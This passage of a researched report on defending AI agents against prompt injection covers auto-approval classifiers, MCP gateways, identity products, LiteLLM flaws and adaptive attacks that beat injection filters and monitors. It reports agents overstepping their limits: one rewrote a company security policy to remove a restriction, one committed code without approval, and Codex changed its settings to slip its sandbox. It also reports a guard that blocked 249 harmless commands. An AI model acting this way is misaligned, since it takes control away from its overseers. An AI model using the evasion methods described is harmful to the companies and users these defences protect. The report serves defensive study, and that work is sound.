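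The result applies to commands that are plainly dangerous when read on their own, which the command in Friendly Fire was not. A programmer who had just asked for a security test would have had good reason to approve a request to run the project's security checker. The 89% figure does not predict how auto mode would handle that attack, and the 13.6% figure probably overstates people's chances of stopping it.

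Results on other material are more mixed. In March the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

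Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who don't.

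Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that automatic review works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even when nothing was reviewing their actions. Review made a clearer difference in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

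Those tests used newer software than AI Now's, including Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, but they used different attacks, so they don't show whether Friendly Fire still works. This matters more now because AI Now's attack depended on auto mode, which users had to choose at the time. From August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it began doing the same in most of its other apps.

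This is probably still an improvement for most users, because many were approving everything or had turned the prompts off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are likely to do that better if the software asks them rarely, and only about large decisions such as whether to approve a plan. In Friendly Fire, however, the plan would have been for Claude to test a library for security flaws, and the user would have approved it.

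## Tool gateways and agent identity products

Approval prompts and automatic reviewers come with the agent, so the agent's maker decides how they work. A company whose staff use agents from several makers may want its own control that covers all of them. It can buy or build a tool gateway or an identity product. An identity product gives each agent its own account with a named owner and a set of permissions. Many companies use both. But a hijacked agent can often act without going through the gateway, and it passes the identity check because its account is genuine.

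### How a gateway checks a call

Without a gateway, an agent connects to each MCP server separately and usually holds a credential for each one. A gateway replaces these with a single connection and holds the server credentials itself. It lists the tools the agent may use and checks each call's tool name and details, such as an email's recipient, against the company's rules. If the rules allow the call, the gateway adds the right credential, forwards the call, records it and returns the result.

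The ride-hailing company Uber described its gateway in October 2026. The gateway serves more than 800 MCP servers and 5,000 tools. A registry records who owns each tool, and a proxy translates agents' calls into the formats that Uber's internal services use. Another program regularly scans the company for new services and adds them to the registry, but leaves each new tool disabled until its owner has reviewed it. This default is important at Uber's size, since an agent could otherwise gain access to a sensitive system just because a programmer elsewhere in the company had built it.

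A gateway can also apply a rule to a series of calls. The researcher Alcides Fonseca designed a prototype, Fronteira, to do this. *The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, quotes the lessons Fonseca published that October. The user writes rules in English, and Fronteira converts them into a formal language that ordinary code can check consistently. If an agent has read something private through one tool, Fronteira can stop it from sending data out through another. Avoiding the lethal trifecta then becomes an enforceable rule, and hostile text can't create an exception because code does the checking. The conversion from English still has to be right, because the code would enforce a badly translated rule just as strictly.

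### Calls that never reach the gateway

Fonseca concluded that Fronteira was "useless for day-to-day security" in the agents people normally use. These agents can open files, browse the web, control desktop programs and contact online services directly. None of these actions go through MCP, so Fronteira never received them.

Fonseca's own project provided an example. He had Codex set up Fronteira's web server by copying another application's configuration. Codex changed a setting that exposed the token for his email service, and spammers sent mail through his account until he noticed. This was a mistake, not a hijacking, but a hijacked agent could make the same change, and a gateway for MCP calls would again have nothing to check.

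Such a gateway would also have missed the web request in ShadowLeak, the settings changes in Forever's tests and the hostile program in Friendly Fire, however good its rules were.

A company can close the other routes by running an agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the gateway. This is practical for a customer service agent with six tools and no command line, but much harder for a coding agent that needs packages and documentation from many places, because each exception gives it another way around the gateway. Willison (2026) made a similar distinction in an online comment in September. He saw almost no reason to use MCP with a coding agent that has unrestricted internet access, since it can contact services directly. He argued that for more restricted agents, MCP makes it easier to choose which services an agent can use, hide the keys from it and keep an audit log.

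In March 2026, when Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft had all just announced MCP gateways, VentureBeat advised buyers to verify that their agents' traffic goes through the gateway, because a badly configured one creates false confidence. One simple test would be to have an agent perform a harmless action and check whether it appears in the gateway's log.

Fonseca still wants formal rules, but he wrote, "I no longer believe in MCP proxies as security boundaries". He wants the rules enforced at the agent's own boundary and developed together with the model and harness. Progent, a research system that checks tool calls, takes a similar approach. An outside company would struggle to develop rules this way alone, because each agent's maker controls the harness and can change it with every release.

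### What an identity check establishes

If an agent uses an employee's login, the company can't easily tell from its logs which actions were the agent's and which were the employee's. An identity product registers the agent as a separate account and records the employee as its owner. The company can then give the agent fewer permissions than the employee has, review what it did and disable it without locking the employee out. Cisco's Duo Agentic Identity, one of the products launched around the RSA security conference in March 2026, links each agent to a human owner and routes its tool calls through Cisco's gateway.

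These are improvements, but Priya's assistant would still pass the identity check after a stranger's email hijacked it. The product can only limit the damage to what the account's permissions allow.

VentureBeat reports two incidents at Fortune 50 companies that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, disclosed at the time of the conference. In one, a chief executive's agent lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident. In the other, which involved a group of 100 agents working in Slack, the workplace messaging service, one agent found a fault in some code and another committed a fix without human approval. The team found out afterwards.

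Kurtz's company sells products meant to catch such behaviour. VentureBeat doesn't name the two customers, so outsiders can't check the details. No attacker was involved in either incident. The first looks like an ordinary permissions mistake, because an agent that can edit a security policy effectively has every permission the policy can grant.

VentureBeat compared the products that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were offering that week:

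| Task | What the products did in March 2026 | What VentureBeat found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Register agents | All four could find or list a company's agents | An identity standard shared by all vendors |
| Notice an agent changing its own rules | CrowdStrike could record the change to a file; Palo Alto Networks tested for the behaviour before deployment | A dedicated way to detect it while the agent was running |
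| Follow work passed between agents | Cisco linked each agent to a human owner; CrowdStrike traced an agent's identity back to its user | A record of the whole chain, and a way for one agent to verify another's authority |
| Retire an agent | All four could find agents that were still running | Confirmation that a retired agent had no working credentials |

Prompt injection is harder to contain without a record of delegation. Suppose a planning agent asks a coding agent to change a file. The coding agent's credentials may be valid, but VentureBeat found nothing in the common login standards, or in MCP, that would let the coding agent check whether a person had authorised the request. If a hostile web page had hijacked the planning agent, the request would look the same. CrowdStrike's Zaitsev argues that an agent acting for someone should never have more privileges than that person. That limit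 is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the unapproved fix in Slack if the person behind the agent was allowed to change the code.

Old credentials accumulate because people try an agent, lose interest and leave it running with its access intact. Etay Maor of Cato Networks calls such agents "ghost agents". Criminals value what agents store. In February 2026, one offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The selling point was the database and keys that the victim's OpenClaw assistant had collected. A ghost agent gives an attacker similar opportunities, and its owner is less likely to notice.

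VentureBeat's table describes products as they were in the week of their launch, so by December buyers should use it as a list of questions for vendors, not as a description of current products. Two of the gaps also depend on shared standards that no vendor can change alone. MCP has changed since the launches, but mainly in how agents and servers identify themselves to each other.

### Stricter rules and old servers

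MCP launched in November 2024 with no rules for checking who was calling a server. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, sets out the revisions that followed:

| Revision | Main change to authentication |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added rules based on OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account through a token instead of a password |
| June 2025 | Required each token request to name the intended server, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another service |
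| November 2025 | Recommended a new way for client programs to identify themselves, using a published description |
| July 2026 | Began phasing out an older method of automatic registration, and required clients to check which login service had sent a response |

None of these changes lets one agent verify another's authority. They also protect only the servers and agents whose developers adopt them. Dhamsania warns that any server built in the protocol's first year probably relies on assumptions that no longer hold under the current rules.

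Even a fully updated server can return hostile text. Once in the context, that text may lead the agent to misuse a different server that the company has good reason to trust. Dhamsania reports that attacks in Unit 42's tests succeeded 78.3% of the time when one agent was connected to five MCP servers. That rate is worrying because five is an ordinary number of connections, but it doesn't show how much of the risk came from having five servers instead of one.

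Companies can limit forgotten agents' access without waiting for a product that verifies an agent's retirement. Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with few permissions, even for MCP traffic inside its own network. When such a token expires, an abandoned agent loses access unless something renews it. Dhamsania also advises developers to fetch credentials for each call, because a company can't effectively revoke a token that a running program keeps in memory.

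Companies also need to know which servers their agents use. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a study by the security company Ox Security of 15,465 MCP servers in three public registries. Of the 5,095 distinct hostnames Ox found, nearly 16% led to servers outside the United States, including in Russia and China. This matters if a company has promised to keep data in one country, because MCP has no setting for location and an agent could send the data elsewhere. For most companies, a server outside the United States isn't a flaw in itself.

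More seriously, over 2% of the hostnames, or more than a hundred, no longer led to a server. Some were available to buy, so a stranger could take over a name that agents still had in their settings. Hertz's team found the same weakness in package names. The study counts servers listed in registries rather than servers that companies use, so it can't show how many agents still try to reach a dead address. A gateway could limit agents to servers on the company's own list, but someone would still have to check that the approved names hadn't expired.

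Ox also tested the permission system in Claude Code with an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another prompt. According to Ox, Anthropic replied that the setting worked as documented and that the model's ability to detect malicious content was not a security boundary. The model's age has little to do with the missing prompt, because the user's earlier choice had removed it. A gateway could help by checking the details of every request against rules that don't depend on what the user clicked.

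### When the gateway is the target

Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both favour putting identity checks and audit logs in a layer in front of every MCP server, according to Dhamsania. One well-run gateway is likely to apply checks more consistently than dozens of developers each writing their own login code. But a gateway also holds many credentials and connections in one place, which has drawn attackers' attention.

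LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects a company's software to more than 100 model providers and can also connect agents to tools through MCP. *Off Guard* (2026), by Shriki and Amitai Cohen of the cloud security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to Wiz's own data. LiteLLM can hold the keys for every provider a company uses, and it has access to every prompt and answer sent through it.

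Attackers exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in the code LiteLLM used to check logins for MCP connections. LiteLLM accepted its own keys but also had to accept tokens for outside services such as GitHub, which it would pass on for those services to check. When a credential failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as an outside token and opened a session, so attackers could connect with a made-up credential.

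An intruder could then use any tool the company had made available to everyone. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for internal knowledge bases, calendars and other "low-risk" tools. That label may fit a knowledge base that only employees can open, but an intruder's access makes it much riskier.

OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) dates the public record of the flaw to July 8, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 1.84.0 as vulnerable. On September 2 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's alert, reproduced by viry.cz, cites "evidence of active exploitation". Shriki and Cohen confirm the listing and saw attackers exploit the flaw on Wiz's decoy servers. This is stronger evidence than a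 laboratory demonstration, although neither source reports how many companies lost data.

Some LiteLLM servers were exposed even without the flaw. Of 3,074 servers that Wiz could reach over the internet, 9.6% accepted a publicly known default key or required no login. A patch doesn't protect a server whose owner never changes the default key. Wiz also found that someone with administrator access could use one of LiteLLM's features to steal credentials for the surrounding cloud account. That feature remains in place because it requires a login and so doesn't count as a vulnerability, but the login offers little protection on servers that accept the default key.

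A compromised gateway can also make the agents behind it act against their users. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a demonstration in which a compromised gateway inserted tool calls into agents such as Claude Code. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because the gateway can change the output after the model produces it. The harness has no obvious reason to reject a tool call that arrives from its usual source.

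The September listing was LiteLLM's third in CISA's catalogue in 2026. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) covers the May listing, and *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (Help Net Security) covers the June one. In mid-October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported warnings about two more flaws.

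A week later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish malicious LiteLLM packages (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). Version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and AI keys, and it was the second attack of this kind on LiteLLM that year (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). A company that installed every release immediately would have been well protected against the login flaw but more exposed to this attack. One that waited a week before routine updates, but made an exception for urgent security fixes, would have had a better chance against both.

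Wiz argues that companies should treat AI gateways as top-tier security assets rather than developer tools, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Wiz sells cloud security, but this record supports its advice well. A company gains little from moving its keys off employees' laptops if it puts them on a server that nobody maintains. At a minimum, the gateway should be unreachable from the public internet unless outsiders need it, and each agent should have access only to the tools it needs for its job.

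### Recording actions instead of judging intent

Gateways and identity products decide whether to allow an action before it happens. CrowdStrike emphasises what the agent then does on the machine. Zaitsev argues that deception is an inherent property of language, so no product can conclusively determine an agent's intent from what it reads or writes. Actions such as starting a program or changing a file are more concrete because they either happened or didn't, and Zaitsev calls observing them "a structured, solvable problem".

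CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to prefer this approach because it sells the monitoring software, Falcon, but its argument is still good. A record that Codex changed a settings file is true regardless of what text led to the change. This monitoring also covers many of the direct actions that Fronteira missed, provided they happen on a monitored machine rather than on a provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak.

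But an accurate record doesn't stop anything unless software or a person reacts to it, and it may arrive too late. In both of Kurtz's incidents, the companies discovered the problem afterwards. VentureBeat doesn't say whether either company was using Falcon, so the incidents are poor evidence for or against it, but they do show that timing can matter. A team can usually undo an unwanted change to its code, but it can't recall a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

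Endpoint software can block some actions in time, as Forever's did with function-color, which already had a bad reputation. A rule can also work without reputation data if the action it blocks is almost always wrong. Few programmers need a coding agent to start a second copy of itself with its sandbox and approval prompts switched off, so software could reasonably block this every time.

Forwarding an email, by contrast, may be right for one request and wrong for the next. The software has to determine what the user asked for and whether forwarding the email serves that purpose. This brings back much of the problem of intent that Zaitsev hoped to avoid.

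VentureBeat suggests recording an agent's normal behaviour before it is deployed, so that the company using it can notice when that behaviour changes. This should suit an agent that processes invoices all day. But a coding agent may work on a different project every week, so software that blocks everything unfamiliar would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

*The layer the agent cannot reach* quotes one user's measurements of a guard built into Claude Code, which was supposed to keep the user's group of agents inside their assigned folders. Over three days, the guard refused 249 commands, but by the user's account none was aimed outside those folders. It also allowed an action it was meant to block, because the agent ran the action from a short script. These figures come from one user and one guard, which judged commands by their form. Checking what a command changes, as Zaitsev proposes,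 should produce fewer errors of this kind.

The remaining difficulty is that monitoring software has to react before the harm is done. In Forever's Codex test, the agent changed its settings and got around its sandbox before it installed the package, so software that reacted to the settings change could have prevented the installation. But a hijacked mail assistant may do nothing that looks unusual until it forwards a document.

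## Filters tested against attackers who adapt

If software can't reliably judge what an agent does, a company can try to keep hostile text from reaching the agent. Many vendors sell filters for this, often with near-perfect detection scores. Most of those scores collapsed when researchers rewrote their attacks to get past a particular filter. One simple kind of filter still worked, but its task was much easier than recognising a hostile email.

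### What a filter checks

An input filter examines text before the agent's model reads it. The crudest filters search for known phrases, but more often the filter is a classifier, a small model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, that scores each new text. If the score passes a threshold, the software removes the text, stops the agent or warns the user. An output filter examines the model's output, such as an answer or a tool call, before it takes effect.

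Input and output filters can both use a guard model, which is a language model with written instructions about what to look for. Some guard models also receive the user's request, so they can compare it with the agent's next action. Anthropic's auto mode filters both input and output.

A small classifier needs little enough compute to run on every email, but it usually checks only the email's text, not what the user asked for. The filter in EchoLeak missed an email that read like advice to a colleague. A guard model that also receives the user's request can do better, but it is a language model too, so any attacker's text it reads may mislead it.

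The threshold is also a compromise. A lower one catches more attacks and blocks more harmless messages.

### Why a fixed list says little

The usual way to test a filter is to run it on a list of known attacks and report the share it catches. This measures how well the filter recognises existing attacks, which may resemble those its developers trained it on, but a real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one.

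If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked email achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one whose attempts are independent.

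Sending a hundred suspicious emails to one office might also attract attention. But an attacker who can buy the filter or download it for free can test emails on a private copy and send only one that gets through.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The best-known test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Four were filters, and the rest relied on carefully worded prompts, extra model training or a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

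The team used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient method uses a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. The team found such methods unreliable and used one against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attempts come closer to success.
- A search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, in a process modelled on evolution.
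- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Each attacker proposed attacks, measured how well they worked and revised the best ones. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

The team tested the filters in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings while exposed to text planted to divert it. The results below are for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed-attack column gives the share of scenarios in which a standard attack template worked. The adaptive column gives the share in which the search found at least one working attack within 800 tries.

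| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The filters added only a few dozen tries to each attack, which is a small number for an automated search. The two that added the most tries also did the most harm to the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the agent completed 39% of its tasks instead of 74%. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave very little protection, even against the fixed attack.

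The results for another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, show even more clearly how fixed tests can mislead. Without a filter, the standard template never worked on it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A company that tried only the template might have decided it didn't need a filter.

The researchers gave the search each filter's verdict and confidence score. A stranger emailing a company wouldn't see either, so one objection is that this help was unrealistic. But an attacker could run three of the four filters privately and read the scores there. Only Google's Model Armor is proprietary.

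The people in the competition had less information. They could watch the agent work, but didn't know which defence, if any, was in use. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Most of their individual attempts failed. Against PromptGuard, between 1% and 24% of submissions worked, depending on the agent's model. That rate can understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one success.

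Attackers do better when they know how a defence works. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden test, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text, so MELON blocks it. On a Llama model from Meta, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON works, and in 95% with them.

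Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a useful part of a larger defence because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. That seems fair, though it is a much weaker claim than many vendors make.

### Newer tests in 2026

Later work found the same gap, though not always as large. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on two small open models, again in AgentDojo. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% of test cases with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The rise was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged 15.8 percentage points across the two models.

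Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so the researchers ran them on only 40, picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. Comparing each filter with no filter on the same cases is fairer.

PIGuard protected Qwen3-4B against fixed attacks but showed no protection against adaptive ones. It cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%, while the average for adaptive attacks was 32.1% without it and 33.8% with it. That small increase means little with so few cases, but any real protection should have been visible. PromptGuard reduced the average success rate from 33.3% to 10.3% for fixed attacks and from 32.1% to 27.9% for adaptive ones.

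The two research teams found different effects of PIGuard on how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. In the test by He and colleagues, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter on Qwen3-4B and slightly fewer on Llama 3.1 8B. Nasr's team saw the completion rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost halve. The teams used different models and may have set up the filter differently. A company thinking of buying a filter would have to measure its effect on the company's own tasks.

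He's team attributes the failures to filters checking whether text resembles an attack. The attacker controls the text and can reword it until the resemblance disappears, while keeping the same goal. The user's request doesn't change, so the team argues that a defence should check whether the agent's next action follows from that request. The team also proposes a training method based on this idea, which gave them a reason to show that existing defences fall short, but the innocuous-looking email used in EchoLeak supports their diagnosis.

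#### Misleading pop-ups

Many web agents use a screenshot of the page as well as, or instead of, its text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for these agents with pop-ups that looked like routine website notices. The button led to a page or file controlled by the attacker, but its address was in the page's code and not in the screenshot, so a defence that checked only the screenshot could not determine where a click would lead. All the pages were local copies and the files were harmless.

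The researchers tested ten defences on an agent that sees only screenshots and eleven on one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had at most ten tries to adapt a page to it. On average, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 92% of runs, by typing into a fake login page, granting a permission or requesting a file.

That figure does not measure the effect of adapting, because the original pop-ups had already succeeded in 89% of runs on one undefended agent and 92% on the other, and most of the defences barely changed this. Adapting mattered for the few defences that had seemed to work, most clearly SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots. On the agent with the list of buttons, the attack success rate against SnapGuard rose from 15.9% of runs to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's early alarms had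 come from a measure of how visually complex the page was, so its good initial score was weak evidence that it could recognise a deceptive notice.

Several of the same defences had stopped almost all of an older set of pop-ups, which stated their malicious purpose openly. The defences scored badly on the newer set, even though it was also fixed and nobody had adapted it to get past them.

DeAction, a guard model that compares each proposed action with the user's task, did better than most. On the agent with the list of buttons, adapted attacks succeeded against it in 74% of runs, compared with at least 80% for each of the others. But it also interrupted 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. The researchers had replaced its original guard model with a small open one, which may have affected both results.

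The researchers also retrained the WARD detector on these pop-up attacks. The retrained detector stopped all of the original attacks, but it also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups on one agent and 39% on the other, up from about 1% before. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. An agent with this filter would have trouble using any website that asks visitors to sign in.

These agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger model might have refused more of the clicks by itself, though the adapted pages also worked on two other models without further changes. Anyone who runs a filter will probably have to keep retraining it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

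### An output filter that held

The strongest evidence for filters comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's hidden developer instructions. An automated attacker posing as a user then tried to extract them. It made ten attempts per round and based later attempts on what had worked best.

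The filter that worked was a few lines of ordinary code that checked each answer before it reached the user and blocked any that contained text from the hidden instructions. The team tested it alone and with all the other defences, running each setup three times for 500 rounds per run, and nothing leaked. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

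None of the other defences lasted 300 rounds by itself. The input filter, which combined a list of forbidden patterns with a language model classifier, failed first, at round 39. A warning in the hidden instructions never to reveal credentials lasted until round 49. Repeating the security rules before and after the rest of the prompt lasted until round 277. Many of these defences looked reasonably good after 25 rounds, which is another reason to distrust short tests.

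The team also removed only the output filter from the combined set-up. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 then leaked fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name, but none revealed a secret. In that run, the weaker defences together protected the secrets, even though each had failed alone.

#### Why a known secret is easier to protect

A login token is a fixed string that the developer knows, so code can check whether it appears in the model's answer. An attacker can persuade the model to reveal the token, but no argument can change the result of that check. An input filter, by contrast, has to recognise requests for the token that can be worded in an unlimited number of ways.

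Legitimate work also never requires the chatbot to show the token to a user, so the filter can block the token every time.

Harmful actions rarely have either advantage. Whether Priya's assistant should forward a document depends on what she asked for, and there is no list of all the harmful emails it might send. Much of the data worth stealing, such as an employee's home address, also has many legitimate uses, which a rule that always blocked it would prevent.

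Even for secrets, the result covers only exact text, because both the filter and the program that counted leaks searched for exact matches. An answer that encoded the token or described it indirectly would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding a check for disguised leaks, though such a check would lose some of the certainty that makes the simple one attractive. This matters in practice for agents, since in ShadowLeak the model encoded the employee's details before sending them out.

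The test also involved a chatbot whose user was the attacker, not an agent reading a stranger's email. An agent can leak a secret through a web address or a message to another service, so the code would have to check every tool call as well as the final answer. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends by name.)

Despite these limits, a company that has to give a model a password should use a filter, because it adds little overhead. It is better to keep passwords out of the model's context altogether and let a separate service use them, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. A tool gateway already does this when it adds the credentials to a call itself.

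### How many alarms are real

All these tests measure how many attacks a filter misses. The harmless messages it blocks can matter just as much, because harmless messages far outnumber attacks in everyday use.

In a hypothetical example, a company's filter checks 1,000,000 items, such as emails and web pages, and 1,000 of them are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

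- It catches 990 hostile items and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 999,000 harmless items, which is 9,990.
- It therefore raises 10,980 alarms, of which about 9% are real.

A filter described as 99% accurate would be wrong in ten of every eleven alarms, because harmless items are so much more common than attacks. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless items, rather than 1%.

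How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a person has to investigate every alarm, they will soon start dismissing them, much as people do with approval prompts. If the filter only keeps an email out of the assistant's summary and tells the user to read it themselves, a false alarm is a minor nuisance. If a false alarm stops a long task halfway through, people may well switch the filter off.

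The 10 missed items aren't a random sample either. An attack written by someone who has practised against the filter is more likely to be among them than an old one copied from the internet. Lowering the threshold might catch a few of these, but it would add to the false alarms.

### How often attacks occur

The example assumes that one item in a thousand is hostile. Published measurements vary enormously, partly because they count different things.

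The *AI Security Report 2026* from Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, uses the company's own monitoring of prompts sent to AI systems. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly the same. By May, long malicious prompts were approaching 1% of the prompts observed, according to the company's July summary. Check Point Research takes this as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat, because long prompts often include outside material such as web pages and documents.

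The company's figure counts alarms, not confirmed attacks. If 1% of prompts were hostile, half of the alarms in the illustrative example would be real. But the same filter would flag 1.1% of items if only 0.1% were hostile, and 1% if none were. Without a false-alarm rate, a figure near 1% is weak evidence of how many attacks there were. The fivefold rise is more informative, since a constant share of false alarms wouldn't produce it. It may reflect more attacks, but a change in the detector or in the kind of documents customers give their agents could also have contributed.

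In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 phrases associated with prompt injection. They found matches on 20,350 pages. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, they confirmed that 9,676 contained prompt injections, or about eight pages in every million.

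At that rate, the filter in the example would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight real ones. The researchers' phrase search was much more precise, since nearly half of the pages it found contained real injections. But it looked only for familiar wording, so it would have missed reworded attacks. Eight in a million is therefore best read as the rate of obvious injections, and the true rate is likely to be higher.

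Website owners had written about four-fifths of the injections themselves, often to keep AI systems from copying their content, to detect automated visitors or to promote something. Most of the pages were not set up to steal from anyone. The most common injection was an instruction to return random numbers. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 of the nearly 25 million hosts in the sample, because a site can add the same instruction to thousands of pages at once.

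Commercial motives appear elsewhere too. Check Point's report cites 50 cases, found by Microsoft, in which 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. When a user clicked a link, their assistant received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An organisation might reasonably want to block these instructions, but they are much less serious than the theft of payroll files.

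Google's search of the public web, described in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), also found a good deal of harmless material. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers searched Common Crawl for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. The results included pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and even helpful guidance for AI systems. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, most of them unsophisticated. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is a relative increase, so the absolute numbers could still be very small.

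Both web searches covered only public pages and looked for familiar wording, so neither could have found an email like EchoLeak's. The low numbers are little reassurance to a company with valuable data, because a targeted attack might need only one email.

The injections that the searches found rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tried a sample on 13 models in 5,200 tests, each of which asked a model to summarise a web page. Models followed the planted instructions most often when they received the page as plain text, in 8% of tests. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Many of the attacks that a filter blocks by looking for familiar wording will therefore be ones that the model would probably have ignored.

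## Models trained to resist injected instructions

Models ignore most crude injections partly because developers train them to. This training improved greatly between late 2025 and late 2026, and some recent models resist more than 99% of a set of attacks that fooled older ones. But in November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a persistent automated attacker could still get its most resistant model to follow injected instructions in about a third of test scenarios.

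### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which text returned by tools ranks below system, developer and user instructions. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Priya's assistant should therefore report or ignore the stranger's request for the lunch menu rather than carry it out.

The training software gives the model tasks that contain planted hostile instructions and rewards it for finishing each task without obeying them. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to respond this way. The training doesn't create the separation between instructions and data that David C says the technology lacks.

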